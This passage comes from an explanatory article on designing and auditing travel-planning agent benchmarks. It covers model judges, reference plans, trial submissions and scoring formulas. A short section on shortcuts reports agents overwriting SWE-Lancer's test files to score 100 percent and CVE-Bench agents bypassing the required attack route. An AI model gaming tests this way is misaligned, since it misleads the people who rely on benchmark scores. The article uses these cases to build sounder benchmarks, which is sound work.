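- Reasons: people reviewed the judges' explanations for 1,825 activities in 50 itineraries and found 93.0 percent of the ratings and reasons consistent with the evidence and the rubric.

Alpha rises with the number of judges, so four judges whose scores vary equally can reach 0.833 with an average correlation of only about 0.56 between pairs. The human review is also weaker than an independent rating, because people saw each judge's score and explanation and may have accepted a plausible argument. In one of the mistakes they found, a judge had treated a 9:02 start as early and given the schedule a 2.

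The judges gave the agents nearly the same scores. The 18 average scores for the simulated experience ranged from 0.476 to 0.518 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the coded feasibility scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.88. Because the judges' scores were so close and agreement on rankings was only moderate, an agent's exact rank on the simulated experience means little.

The judges' scores are also a weak indicator of whether a trip would work. Qwen3.6-35B scored lowest on feasibility and on meeting the user's stated requirements, but the judges gave it the fourth-highest score for the simulated experience. A benchmark that relied on the judges alone would have ranked it near the top.

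### Dividing the work between code and judges

Model judges are still useful for qualities that are hard to reduce to rules. Three museums may all be open and within reach of one another, yet visiting them all in one day could exhaust someone travelling with elderly parents in hot weather. Code can add up the walking time, but the builder would need to set a threshold for every combination of age, heat and distance. A model judge can consider these factors together, but it has no experience of fatigue, and Trip+ acknowledges that testing with real travellers is still necessary.

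Scores computed by code aren't a conclusive measure of quality either. *TripScore* (2025) reports that its evaluator agreed with travel experts 60.75 percent of the time, which it calls moderate agreement. The evaluator still did better than several language-model judges, so benchmark builders who use a model to judge quality should compare its ratings with people's ratings on their own tasks.

For facts and arithmetic, a model judge adds errors that code would avoid. Xiao and colleagues had to specify in their shopping judge's prompt that 199 reviews do not satisfy a request for more than 200, which code can check with one comparison. Their judge also receives only the first 3,000 characters of the product details, so it may have to score a large cart with some of those details missing.

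A builder can assign each question by asking whether two careful people with the request and the database would have to reach the same answer:

- If they would, code should decide. This covers prices, opening hours, overlapping activities and whether a hotel exists.
- If they would agree but the answer is in free text, a model should extract the fields and code should decide. The builder should publish the parser's error rate.
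- If they could reasonably disagree, as they might about whether a day is too tiring, a judge should give a separate score, with its agreement with people reported alongside.

The judge's score should never make up for a failed check. For the weekend trip, code would reject plan B as over budget, and a judge would compare plan C only with other feasible plans.

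## Testing the checker with human reviewers and trial plans

A checker can fail a plan that a traveller could have followed (a false rejection) or pass a plan that would go wrong (a false pass). Neither error is visible in the final pass rate, and the two can cancel out. Benchmark builders look for false rejections by running plans known to be good through the checker, and for false passes by running plans known to be bad.

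### Running good plans through the checker

Every solvable task should already have one good plan, called its reference plan. Running all the reference plans through the checker catches many programming mistakes. Suppose a bar is open from 18:00 to 2:00, and the code requires every visit to end at an earlier clock time than closing. The checker would wrongly reject a visit from 21:00 to 22:00, because 22 is more than 2. A single reference plan with an evening at the bar would reveal the bug. Builders should repeat the test whenever they change a rule or the database.

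Reference plans also led Qi and colleagues to cap TREK's required visit lengths at 60 minutes. Without the cap, each visit would have had to last the full minimum in the attraction's record, and 26 percent of the timed visits in plans that human reviewers had approved would have been too short. The share of plans that failed could have been much higher, because one short visit is enough to fail a plan. If each plan had four timed visits and the short ones were spread at random, about 70 percent of plans would have failed.

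The cap probably makes the checker accept some plans it should reject. TREK's own guide to visit lengths lists three to eight hours for a theme park, but the checker now accepts a one-hour visit. A more precise fix would be to ask reviewers for the shortest acceptable visit to each type of attraction.

Reference plans can't show that a rule is faulty if their writers had to follow it. In TravelPlanner, a student's plan counted only if it passed the checking script. A student who chose the same café for breakfast twice would have had to change the plan, and the finished set would leave out the original, even though it was sensible. Builders therefore also need plans from people who know the request and the database but haven't seen the rules. Whenever one of these plans fails, someone should decide whether the plan or the rule is wrong.

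A builder can easily create more good plans by making harmless edits to an existing one. In plan C, the feasible plan for the weekend trip, the builder could replace one lunch with another at the same price, or start the museum visit half an hour earlier while the museum is open. Both versions should pass. A version that costs exactly $800 should also pass, because that is the travellers' full budget.

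### What human reviewers looked at

TravelPlanner, DeepPlanning and TREK all used human reviewers, but gave them different jobs.

| Benchmark | Reviewers | What they reviewed | What they did about problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | the researchers themselves | every request and reference plan | corrected the errors they found |
| DeepPlanning | human experts | each request's wording and the task as a whole | revised tasks to have natural language, clear logic and a reachable solution |
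| TREK | 10 doctoral researchers and 5 travel-industry practitioners | reference plans for all 533 solvable tasks | rated them from 1 to 5 and suggested changes |

Xie and colleagues knew what they meant by each TravelPlanner request, so they could easily miss an ambiguity that would confuse others. The experts who worked with Zhang and colleagues on DeepPlanning looked for unclear requests. But confirming that a task has a solution doesn't test whether the checker would reject other good solutions.

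Each reviewer on TREK's panel rated 50 plans, for a total of 750 ratings with a mean of 4.25. Each rating was a single score covering both how realistic the plan was and whether a traveller could follow it as written. Qi and colleagues revised plans that got low or conflicting ratings, then had them checked again. The mean therefore probably describes the plans before revision, and the released versions should be somewhat better.

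About 40 percent of the plans had more than one rating. Only one person rated each of the remaining plans, roughly 320 in all, so the ratings can't show whether reviewers would have disagreed about them. The mean rating also doesn't show how many plans the reviewers thought unworkable. A mean of 4.25 could come from three quarters of the ratings being 4 and the rest 5, or from three quarters being 5 and the rest 2. A separate yes-or-no question about whether a traveller could follow the plan would have provided that count.

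### Submitting bad plans

To test an individual rule, a builder can take a reference plan and introduce one fault. For example, moving plan C's museum visit to after closing time should make the plan fail only the opening-hours check. If the plan passes that check, the check is broken. If it also fails an unrelated check, the builder should find out why before using the results to explain agents' mistakes.

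Plans from real agents can contain faults that a benchmark builder might not think of. Chen and colleagues describe a plan for a seven-day trip in which GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, left out days 4 to 6 but still reported a total of 4,200 RMB, exactly the budget. A checker that only added up the listed items might approve the plan's cost because the missing days would add nothing to the total.

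An empty plan is another useful test, because many rules apply only to what a plan contains. It has no invented hotels or overlapping visits, and it costs nothing. According to the OSU NLP Group, TravelPlanner's breakdown of GPT-4-Turbo's results excludes plans with invented entries or missing key information from the hard-constraint figures, because the script can't evaluate them properly. If these plans are also left out of the total, an agent that returned one complete plan and 99 empty ones would get a hard-constraint score based only on the complete plan.

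Qi and colleagues report closing several loopholes in TREK. They don't say how they found each one, but a builder could expose all of them with simple trial submissions.

| Trial submission | How it could gain credit | TREK's current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Empty plan | it breaks no rule about entries it doesn't have | a plan that books nothing is invalid |
| No times | there is nothing to compare with opening hours or travel times | a missing time counts as a violation |
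| Almost no activities | one well-timed visit gives a perfect opening-hours score | the score is divided by the number of overnight cities if there are fewer visits than cities |
| Same gap between all events | the earlier travel-time rule demanded less time beyond 300 km than at 300 km | the required time never falls as distance grows |
| Half the searches skipped | the earlier efficiency score penalised only extra tool calls | missing calls also lower the score |

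A trial plan for the travel-time rule should mix short and long journeys. If every gap between events is an hour, the current formula accepts a walk to a neighbouring gallery, which needs 45 minutes, but rejects a trip to a castle 100 kilometres away, which needs 115 minutes.

The efficiency score, which TREK reports separately from the pass rate, compares an agent's tool calls with the minimum the task should need. Under the earlier version, an agent that made half the required searches for a three-city trip got a perfect score. Now, if a task needs 14 calls, an agent that makes 7 scores at most 0.5. Each surplus call lowers the score by 0.1.

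This repair may penalise some efficient agents. The minimum is based on one hotel search per city, but the hotel tool accepts several cities in one call. An agent that searches several cities at once will lose marks for searching too little unless the combined search counts once for each city. A builder can check for this problem by submitting a correct plan made with combined searches.

Two more trial plans would test the limits of TREK's published rules. One is a week in a single city with a hotel every night and only one activity, a one-hour museum visit. The rules require only one attraction in each overnight city, so this plan could pass if its bookings suited the traveller. A traveller could follow it but would have very little to do. DeepPlanning would reject it because it requires more activity on a full day of sightseeing.

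The other trial plan ends one day at 22:00 and starts the next at 8:00 in a city more than 4,900 kilometres away. The journey takes longer than the ten hours available, according to TREK's formula. The travel-time check compares only events on the same day, on the assumption that a night leaves ample time for travel, so it would miss this journey. The trial would show whether another rule catches it.

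### Scores earned without doing the task

Running a trivial agent, such as one that always returns nothing, shows how many points an agent can score on a benchmark without doing any work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran this test on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark counts these tasks as solved if the booking database is unchanged at the end. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38 percent, compared with 35 percent for an agent built on GPT-4o.

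A second trivial agent printed the entire database. Some tasks only require the reply to contain certain text, so this agent passed those as well and scored 40 percent.

TREK avoids the first problem by accepting a refusal only if it names the cause. Because of the second problem, TREK's checker should also be tested with a refusal that blames the budget, the route and a missing hotel all at once. The checker should reject that refusal, since otherwise an agent could earn credit without diagnosing anything.

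Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It separates task validity, meaning that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested, from outcome validity, meaning that a passing score really indicates success. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, with outcome validity in seven, and with reporting in all ten. Several of the faults have counterparts in planning benchmarks:

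- In SWE-Lancer, which tests software engineering, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100 percent without solving a task. A planning agent must likewise have no access to the checker or the reference plans.
- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or memory layout. It overestimated how often the code was correct by about 31 percentage points. A travel checker tested only on short trips for one person could miss errors in the same way.
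- OSWorld, which tests computer use, relied on live websites that later changed. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

The checklist also recommends looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, they may have found a shortcut. While revising CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one type of attack. The agents had been contacting a server directly instead of making a web application do it, as the task required. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which applies the checklist to machine-learning research tasks, also used pilot runs to find shortcuts. Its final scores come from a separate agent running standard evaluation code, so the agent being tested can't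 grade its own work.

### The dispute over NATURAL PLAN

An odd pattern also led La Malfa and colleagues to find problems in NATURAL PLAN, which compares each answer with a single stored plan. They noticed that models scheduled meetings well but planned trips badly, so they inspected the tasks by hand.

The benchmark's trip problems count a travel day for both cities. For example, 16 city days in Helsinki, Barcelona and Florence fit into a 14-day trip only if days 5 and 9 each count twice. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini rejected this convention and counted each travel day once, which makes the trip impossible. La Malfa and colleagues call the convention ambiguous and say it can be unrealistic for long journeys.

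The stored answer is also defensible, because an agent could notice that 16 days don't fit into 14 and work out the convention. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 98.4 percent suggests that models can do this. Zheng and colleagues also gave models five solved examples in their main tests, which would have shown how to count. The stored answers therefore seem consistent, but they depend on a rule that the request doesn't state. Stating the rule in one added sentence would remove the ambiguity, and a rerun with that sentence would show how much of GPT-5.4's low score on trips came from counting days differently.

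A clearer fault in some of the calendar tasks is that they have several valid times but only one stored answer, like the meeting between Harold and Patrick. La Malfa and colleagues also found this. A program could find every such task by testing each possible time against everyone's calendar. A working day from 9:00 to 17:00 has 16 half-hour slots starting on the hour or half-hour, and a five-day week has 80. The same approach works for trips where only the order of the cities is unknown, because even ten cities have just 3,628,800 possible orders.

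Researchers still use the stored answers. *Object Aligner* (2026), for example, scores 200 of the trip tasks by exact match. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a rule-based checker to measure the share of constraints each itinerary satisfies. This avoids failing valid alternatives, but it also gives partial credit to plans that break some constraints, so a higher score on this measure doesn't show how many valid plans exact matching had rejected. A researcher would have to count the plans that satisfy every constraint but differ from the stored answer.

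TravelPlanner's requests also need to be checked for label errors. The OSU NLP Group says on its project page that human verification guarantees a feasible solution for every request, and the page lists no corrections. The lack of corrections is weak evidence that the data and script are free of errors, because users may fix problems in their own copies without reporting them.

### Whether every gap is the agent's fault

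TREK's reference plans get full marks, which shows that every task can be passed. Qi and colleagues argue from this that when an agent scores below full marks, the cause is the agent's limitations and not an overly strict checker. But the checker could still reject good plans that differ from the reference plans.

A checker that uses exact matching always accepts its stored answer but can reject other correct answers. In their comparison of benchmarks, Qi and colleagues report that NATURAL PLAN's reference answers reach the maximum score. However, the checker for its calendar tasks rejects some correct meeting times.

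TREK's own rule on visit lengths illustrates the same point. If the researchers had kept the full minimum and lengthened the visits in their reference plans, every reference plan would still have scored full marks, but the checker would have kept failing agents for visits that human reviewers found acceptable.

Qi and colleagues also tried lowering the score a plan needs on each check from 1.0 to 0.95, and no agent's result changed by more than one task. This is a weaker test of leniency than it seems, because most mistakes lower the score by much more than 0.05. A plan with one of its four visits outside opening hours scores 0.75 on that check, and a plan with one such visit would need at least 20 visits in total to reach 0.95. For the budget, the lower threshold allows an overspend of only about 1.3 percent.

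Part of the gap may come from the test setup, which limits agents to 15 counted tool calls. By the benchmark's count, a round trip to three cities with flights, hotels, attractions and cars needs 14, which leaves one call for correcting a mistake or looking up a hotel by name. Qi and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the gap reflects both the model and the fixed setup it runs in.

The TREK paper accepts that full marks for the reference plans don't show that the checker captures everything that makes an itinerary good. It calls a comparison between TREK's rankings and independent human ratings the most valuable next step.

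### Judging agents' plans without seeing the verdict

In such a study, people would judge plans written by agents without knowing which ones had passed. It could work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of accepted plans and a random sample of rejected plans from each agent.
2. Put all the plans in the same layout and remove the agents' names, the scores and any claims such as "within budget".
3. Mix in some reference plans and some plans with a known fault.
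4. Give each plan to two reviewers, along with the request and the relevant database records.
5. Ask whether a traveller could follow the plan as written and whether it meets the request, then ask separately how good the trip would be.
6. After the reviewers have answered, show them any failed checks and ask whether each failure would matter to the traveller.

The planted faults show how closely the reviewers are reading. If reviewers miss half of these faults, their approval of a plan the checker rejected is weak evidence that the checker was wrong. The final question helps to separate a reviewer's oversight from a bad rule. A reviewer may have missed a closing time, or may have seen that no attraction had fast Wi-Fi and decided that it didn't matter.

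The results can be used to correct an agent's pass rate:

```
a = share of accepted plans that reviewers find infeasible
r = share of rejected plans that reviewers find feasible

corrected rate = pass rate × (1 − a) + (1 − pass rate) × r
```

GPT-5.6 passed 46.2 percent of TREK's solvable tasks, with about 246 accepted plans and 287 failures. If reviewers found 2 percent of the accepted plans infeasible and 10 percent of the failures feasible (*r* = 0.10), the corrected rate would be about 51 percent. An agent with a lower pass rate has more rejected plans, so the same *r* would raise its score further. But a weak agent's rejected plans are probably worse on average, so researchers should estimate *r* separately for each agent.

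Some published work covers parts of this study. For Behavior2Trip, Cheng and colleagues manually examined 180 sampled outputs and sorted the errors into five classes. They report that the outputs were usually complete and correctly formatted, but most of the plans weren't directly usable. This supports checking feasibility, although a list of errors doesn't show how often an automatic verdict was wrong. The human comparisons in *TripScore* and Trip+ concerned plan quality, not whether each feasibility check was right.

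### An audit list with sample sizes

If the checker makes no errors on a random sample of *n* plans, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. That limit is about 5 percent for 60 plans and 1 percent for 300. It applies only to plans like those in the sample, so testing on even hundreds of reference plans reveals little about the checker's error rate on the unusual plans that agents write.

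If reviewers find errors, the estimate is less precise. Suppose they find that 10 of 100 plans the checker rejected are feasible. The true share of feasible plans among all its rejections could plausibly be between 5 and 17 percent. Counting those plans as passes would add 3 to 9 percentage points to GPT-5.6's pass rate.

| Test | Suggested size | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Reference plans | all of them, after every change to the rules or data | every plan passes |
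| Harmless edits to reference plans | 300 | every plan passes |
| Plans with one fault | 20 for each rule, including some just over the limit | each plan fails the rule it breaks |
| Trivial agents that return nothing, always refuse or list every answer | every task | no credit on any task |
| Tasks with one stored answer | every task, by exhaustive search | exactly one valid answer |
| Plans by people who haven't seen the rules | 60 | a good reason for every failure |
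| Agents' plans, judged blind | 100 accepted and 100 rejected for each main agent | few disagreements, with the rates published |

A builder who can collect only 100 human judgments should use them on agents' plans that failed exactly one check, because a single mistaken rule would be enough to make the verdict on those plans wrong.

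## Scoring partial success

A checker returns a list of passed and failed checks for each plan, but people who compare agents usually want a single number. Benchmark builders therefore have to choose how to combine these results, and their choice can determine which of two agents scores higher.

### Delivery, micro, macro and final pass rates

Xie and colleagues report four kinds of rate for TravelPlanner:

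```
delivery rate   = tasks with a plan / all tasks
micro pass rate = constraints passed, summed over all plans
                  / constraints that apply, summed over all plans
macro pass rate = plans that pass every constraint of one kind / all plans
final pass rate = plans that pass every constraint of both kinds / all plans
```

They calculate the micro and macro rates separately for commonsense and hard constraints. Suppose plans A, B and C for the weekend trip were one agent's answers to three tasks:

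| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 3 plans for 3 tasks | 100% |
| Commonsense micro | (6 + 8 + 8) / 24 | 22/24, or 92% |
| Hard micro | (2 + 1 + 2) / 6 | 5/6, or 83% |
| Commonsense macro | B and C pass | 2/3 |
| Hard macro | A and C pass | 2/3 |
| Final | only C passes | 1/3 |

The final pass rate is lower than both macro rates because A and B fail different kinds of constraint. If one plan had contained all the faults, the other two would have been feasible and all three rates would have been 2/3. The macro rates alone therefore don't determine the final pass rate.

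A micro rate gives more weight to requests with more constraints. A request with three hard constraints counts three times as much as one with only a budget constraint, whereas a macro rate counts each plan once.

Builders also have to decide how to score tasks for which the agent returned no usable plan. *TripScore*, a benchmark from the travel company Trip.com, calculates its commonsense pass rate only over plans that pass its format checks. The planning method HyperTree, running on the small model Qwen3-8B, scored 100 percent on real users' requests by this measure. But it had produced only 10 plans that passed the format checks for 219 requests, or 4.56 percent. If *TripScore* had divided by all requests, the commonsense pass rate would also have been 4.56 percent.

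### How the choice of score reverses a ranking

Plans A and B are both infeasible, but a builder may still want to know which is closer to working. The answer depends on the score:

| Score | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all ten checks passed | 0.80 | **0.90** | 1 |
| Composite, all-or-nothing user requirements | **0.875** | 0.50 | 1 |
| Composite, graded budget | 0.875 | **0.94** | 1 |
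| Fully correct | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Plan B leads when every check counts equally, because it fails one check and A fails two.

The all-or-nothing composite follows Zhang and colleagues' method for DeepPlanning's travel tasks. It averages the share of commonsense checks passed with a score for the user's requirements, which is 1 if the plan meets them all and 0 otherwise. Plan A gets (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875. Plan B gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, because it goes over budget and therefore gets no credit for the pet-friendly hotel.

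The last composite grades the budget with a formula from TREK:

```
budget score = exp(−4 × overspend / budget)
```

Plan B is $50, or 6.25 percent, over the $800 budget, so it scores exp(−0.25) = 0.78 on budget. Averaging this with full marks for the hotel gives 0.89 for the user's requirements, and the plan scores 0.94 overall. B would outscore A until it overspent by about $139.

DeepPlanning's published results contain similar reversals:

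| Agent | Average composite score | Travel plans fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 85.8 | 35.0% |
| o3 | 66.1 | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-Max, with thinking | 62.8 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 62.4 | 5.9% |

OpenAI's o3 has a higher composite score than Qwen3-Max but produces fewer fully correct plans. The difference in correct plans is only about six of the 240 tasks, so a new set of tasks might not show the same reversal. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Flash have almost equal composite scores, but Qwen3-Max produces more than twice as many fully correct plans, which is better evidence that the composite can miss differences in full correctness.

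In the shopping tasks, Qwen3-Max put 82.6 percent of the right products in its carts, and Gemini 3 Flash put in 80.6 percent. But Gemini's cart was exactly right in 51.7 percent of tasks, compared with 43.5 percent for Qwen3-Max. The product score divides the number of matching products by the number in the stored reference cart, so only the exact-match score penalises unwanted extras.

### Weights and groups

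Weighting the two halves of a composite score equally can make individual mistakes count very unequally. In the weekend trip, failing a commonsense check lowers the composite by 1/16, while breaking a user requirement lowers it by 8/16. Overspending by $50 therefore lowers the score as much as failing all eight commonsense checks. With all-or-nothing scoring of the user's requirements, plan A scores higher than plan B only if those requirements carry more than 20 percent of the weight.

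A builder can also change the weights unintentionally by splitting a check. DeepPlanning tests separately whether hotels, attractions, meals and transport exist in the database. If the builder of the weekend task did the same, the task would have 11 commonsense checks instead of eight. Plan A would pass nine of them, and its share would rise from 75 to 82 percent although the plan had not changed.

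Zhang and colleagues prevent this by putting the four tests in one all-or-nothing dimension. But the result depends on which checks share a group. Suppose the builder sorted the weekend trip's eight commonsense checks into four pairs. If the minimum-stay and opening-hours checks were in the same pair, plan A would fail one pair and get a composite of 0.875. If they were in different pairs, it would fail two and get 0.75.

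Grouping checks makes most sense when they detect the same mistake. An agent that invents a hotel may fail checks of the hotel's name, price and location, and counting all three failures would penalise one error three times. There is little reason to group checks of a minimum stay and a closing time, because these are separate facts in separate records.

### Gates

A gate stops a plan from making up for a serious fault with good work elsewhere. Qi and colleagues reject a TREK plan outright if it does any of the following:

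- books nothing
- includes an invented flight, hotel, attraction or car
- schedules most of its visits outside opening hours
- leaves out something the user specifically named

Qi and colleagues considered scoring truthfulness as the share of a plan's entries that exist in the database. A plan with 20 entries and one invented hotel would then score 0.95, even though the travellers would have nowhere to sleep. Qi and colleagues therefore give such a plan zero for truthfulness and use the share only to measure how serious the problem is.

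TREK ignores capitalization when it compares hotel names, but the names must otherwise match. An agent that shortened a real hotel's name would presumably get the same zero as one that made up a hotel. The score is a fair test of whether the agent followed the instruction to copy names exactly, but a zero is weaker evidence that it fabricated a booking.

Plan A would fail TREK's gates because its only museum visit is after closing time. Plan B would pass them, since TREK grades the budget instead of using it as a gate. Both would still count as failures in TREK's main score, which requires full marks on every check. The budget grade only shows researchers how far over budget the failed plans were.

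Benchmark builders disagree about how strict a budget should be. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that travel constraints should be flexible and that a plan slightly over budget can still be good. That suits a traveller who named $800 as a rough target but not one who has only $800 to spend. A builder can state in the request whether the limit is firm, then fail any plan that exceeds a firm limit and use a graded score for rough limits.

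### Arithmetic and geometric means

TREK also combines four rates for each agent. Satisfaction is the share of tasks where the plan meets all stated and implied needs, and truthfulness is the share where it contains no invented entries. Executability is the share where the plan fits opening hours and travel times, and infeasibility handling is the share of impossible tasks that the agent diagnoses correctly.

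Qi and colleagues combine the four rates using the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. A low rate pulls this mean down further than it would an arithmetic mean, in which very high truthfulness can offset a schedule nobody could follow. The table shows both means, calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Solvable tasks fully correct |
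|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 46.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 66.0 | 59.8 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.5 | 43.8 | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.1 | 48.0 | 12.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks fifth of the 15 agents by arithmetic mean, eighth by geometric mean, and tenth by the share of solvable tasks it gets fully right. It rarely invents entries (94.6 percent truthfulness), but only 14.1 percent of its results pass the executability checks.

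Neither mean can replace that last measure, because both combine rates for the whole benchmark and don't reflect which tasks passed each check. An agent could meet every need on half of the solvable tasks and write workable schedules only on the other half. If it also never invented anything and diagnosed every impossible task, its arithmetic mean would be 75 and its geometric mean 71, even though it never produced a feasible plan.

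A geometric mean can also act as a gate when applied to a single plan. If the user's requirements are scored all-or-nothing, plan B gets 1 for common sense and 0 for the requirements, so its geometric mean is 0. TREK replaces a rate of zero with a tiny positive number so that one zero doesn't erase all other differences between agents.

### TripCraft's continuous scores

Pass-or-fail checks can't distinguish a lunch at 12:30 from one at 16:00 if both fall within the restaurant's hours. *TripCraft* adds five scores that vary continuously, using figures from plans written by people:

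| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Meals | how close each meal's time and length are to the average in the human plans |
| Attractions | how close each visit is to the expected length, multiplied by the probability of that number of attractions |
| Spatial | how far each place is from the nearest public transport stop |
| Persona | how similar the names of the places are to words describing the traveller |
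| Ordering | how closely each day's sequence of places matches the reference plan |

The meal score follows a bell curve. If a meal's time and length are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to:

```
meal score = exp(−(a² + b²) / 2)

a = (meal time − average time) / standard deviation of times
b = (meal length − average length) / standard deviation of lengths
```

On three-day trips, lunches in the human plans last 67 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 22 minutes. A lunch at the usual time that lasts 88 minutes, one standard deviation above the average, scores about 0.61.

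These averages come from a limited set of human plans, and some look unreliable. The standard deviation of breakfast length is 14 minutes on three-day trips but 86 minutes on five-day trips, so a 90-minute breakfast at the usual time scores about 0.04 on a three-day trip and 0.96 on a five-day trip. A few unusual plans may have caused the difference. A benchmark builder could remove them or use the same figures for all trip lengths.

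*TripCraft*'s attraction score is on a different scale from its other four scores. It multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by the probability of visiting exactly as many attractions as the plan includes, and under the benchmark's settings that probability never exceeds about 0.37. GPT-4o's average attraction scores were between 0.006 and 0.017. Averaging the five scores without rescaling them would give attractions almost no influence on the result.

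The spatial score is easier to interpret. A place beside a stop gets 1, one a kilometre away gets 0.9 and one five kilometres away gets 0.5. That last score may be too high for a relaxed traveller without a car, who would have to walk the five kilometres.

The persona score compares numerical representations of words, so a place can score well because of its name. For example, a noisy hotel called "Tranquil Gardens" might score well for someone who wants to relax.

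The ordering score can again penalize a good plan for differing from a single reference answer. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the agent's sequence into the reference, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. If the reference day is hotel, museum, restaurant, park, hotel, an equally practical day that swaps the museum and the park needs two replacements in five places, so it scores 0.6.

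*TripCraft* also tested the effect of giving GPT-4o the figures behind the scores. On three-day trips, the average meal score rose from 0.56 to 0.70, while the final pass rate fell from 3.47 to 1.74 percent. On seven-day trips, the meal score rose from 0.61 to 0.80, but no plan passed every check in either condition. *TripCraft* describes this as a trade-off between the new scores and the constraints. The evidence for a trade-off is weak, since at most a dozen three-day plans passed in either condition, but the results show that a quality score can improve without more plans becoming feasible.

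### Comparing plans with real itineraries

TripTailor compares each agent's plan with an itinerary that a travel agency offered to real customers. Its test set has 703 requests for trips in China. A plan gets credit in the strictest score, the final surpassing rate, only if it passes the checks for feasibility and sensible planning and beats the real itinerary on personal fit.

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o rate how well the two plans fit the request, reading them in both orders, and the benchmark averages their ratings. A smaller model, trained to distinguish a request's own itinerary from one for a similar request, scores the plans separately. The agent's plan wins if it gets either the higher average rating or the higher score from the smaller model.

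| Approach | Passes every check | Also beats the real itinerary | Share of passing plans that win |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.4% | 7.8% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 7.5% | 35% |
| Fixed workflow with GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 16.2% | 26% |

GPT-4o's plans pass the checks about 50 percent more often than DeepSeek-V3's, but the two models' plans beat the real itineraries about equally often. Shen and colleagues conclude that meeting constraints doesn't guarantee a good plan. The right-hand column supports this conclusion, though DeepSeek-V3's passing plans may have been for easier requests. Comparing the models only on requests that both passed would remove this problem.

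A language model wrote each request, including the budget and the price range for meals, from the real itinerary, so the comparison favours that itinerary over an equally good trip with a different emphasis.

The benchmark also measures the average straight-line distance between consecutive stops, which is 17.1 kilometres in GPT-4o's plans and 7.3 in the real ones. This comparison doesn't depend on a judge's taste, and it reveals needless travel that the pass-or-fail checks miss. Shen and colleagues report it separately because no particular distance counts as correct.

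### Simulating the trip

Chen and colleagues simulate each TravelEval plan from start to finish, so that a delay at one stop can affect the next. They use real road distances and estimate the queue at each attraction:

```
queue = usual queue for this type of attraction
        × factor for the date
        × factor for the time of day
```

If the usual queue were 20 minutes, doubled for a holiday and multiplied by 1.5 for midday, the traveller would wait an hour. A two-hour visit would then leave only one hour inside.

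The benchmark has 22 measures in six dimensions: accuracy, compliance, temporality (use of time), spatiality (efficiency of routes), economy (value for money) and utility (variety and quality of the experience).

In the simulation, visits in Claude Code's plans took up about 70 percent of the time set aside for attractions, once queues were included. They filled only 20 percent of the day, counted from when the traveller left the hotel, and routes were 28 percent longer than the best possible route. Each figure suggests a different improvement, which an overall score would not show. The estimates depend on the queue factors, so a builder would need to check those factors against real waiting times before treating a small difference between agents as meaningful.

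A higher value isn't always better for the traveller. Filling more of the day with visits improves the time measures, but someone on a slow holiday may want an empty afternoon. Chen and colleagues partly address this with a separate measure that compares the number of attractions per day with the median for that style of travel in travellers' published accounts.

### Grading how serious a mistake is

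*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each plan two scores. Correctness is 1 if the plan is sound, executable and complete, and 0 otherwise. The plan grade runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and separates near misses from fundamental failures. A language-model judge gives both scores and labels the type of error, such as misunderstanding the goal or breaking a constraint.

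In one set of tasks, the agent has to write a complete plan before it acts:

| Agent | Average grade | Correct plans | Estimated grade of incorrect plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 74.5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 19.5% | 0.53 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 0.49 | 8.4% | 0.44 |

The right-hand column is based on the assumption that every correct plan received a grade of 1. It suggests that GPT-5 makes fewer mistakes and comes closer to a correct plan when it fails. Four in five of GPT-4o's plans were wrong, but someone used to school marks might read its 0.62 as a modest pass.

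If a judge gives each plan a single grade, the benchmark's builder doesn't have to choose a weight for each kind of fault, but the judge has to weigh the faults itself. Two judges could agree on every fault in a plan and still grade it 0.4 and 0.8. If code has already found the faults, the builder can publish them beside the grade so readers can see what the judge was weighing.

### Whether to give partial credit

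The main argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that one fault can ruin a trip. Plan A, for example, passes eight of its ten checks, but the travellers can't book its hotel. An all-or-nothing score also needs no weights for the checks, and agents can't raise it by passing many easy ones.

All-or-nothing scoring treats very different failures alike. On TREK, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-Next-80B each got two of the solvable tasks (0.4 percent) fully right. But Llama passed the checks on opening hours and travel times in 22.9 percent of cases, compared with 3.9 percent for Qwen. A developer choosing which model to improve would want to know that. All-or-nothing scores are also more vulnerable to a mistaken rule.

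Partial credit makes sense when a person will review the plan, since a reviewer could repair plan B by changing the hotel. The number of failed checks is only a rough guide to how much work a repair takes. Plan B's overspend is obvious to anyone who adds up the prices, but a reviewer would notice plan A's minimum-stay problem only by reading the hotel's record. Researchers could measure the work directly by giving people the agents' drafts and recording how long they take to find and fix the faults, and how many they miss.

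The best score therefore depends on the decision it has to inform:

| Decision | Suitable score |
|---|---|
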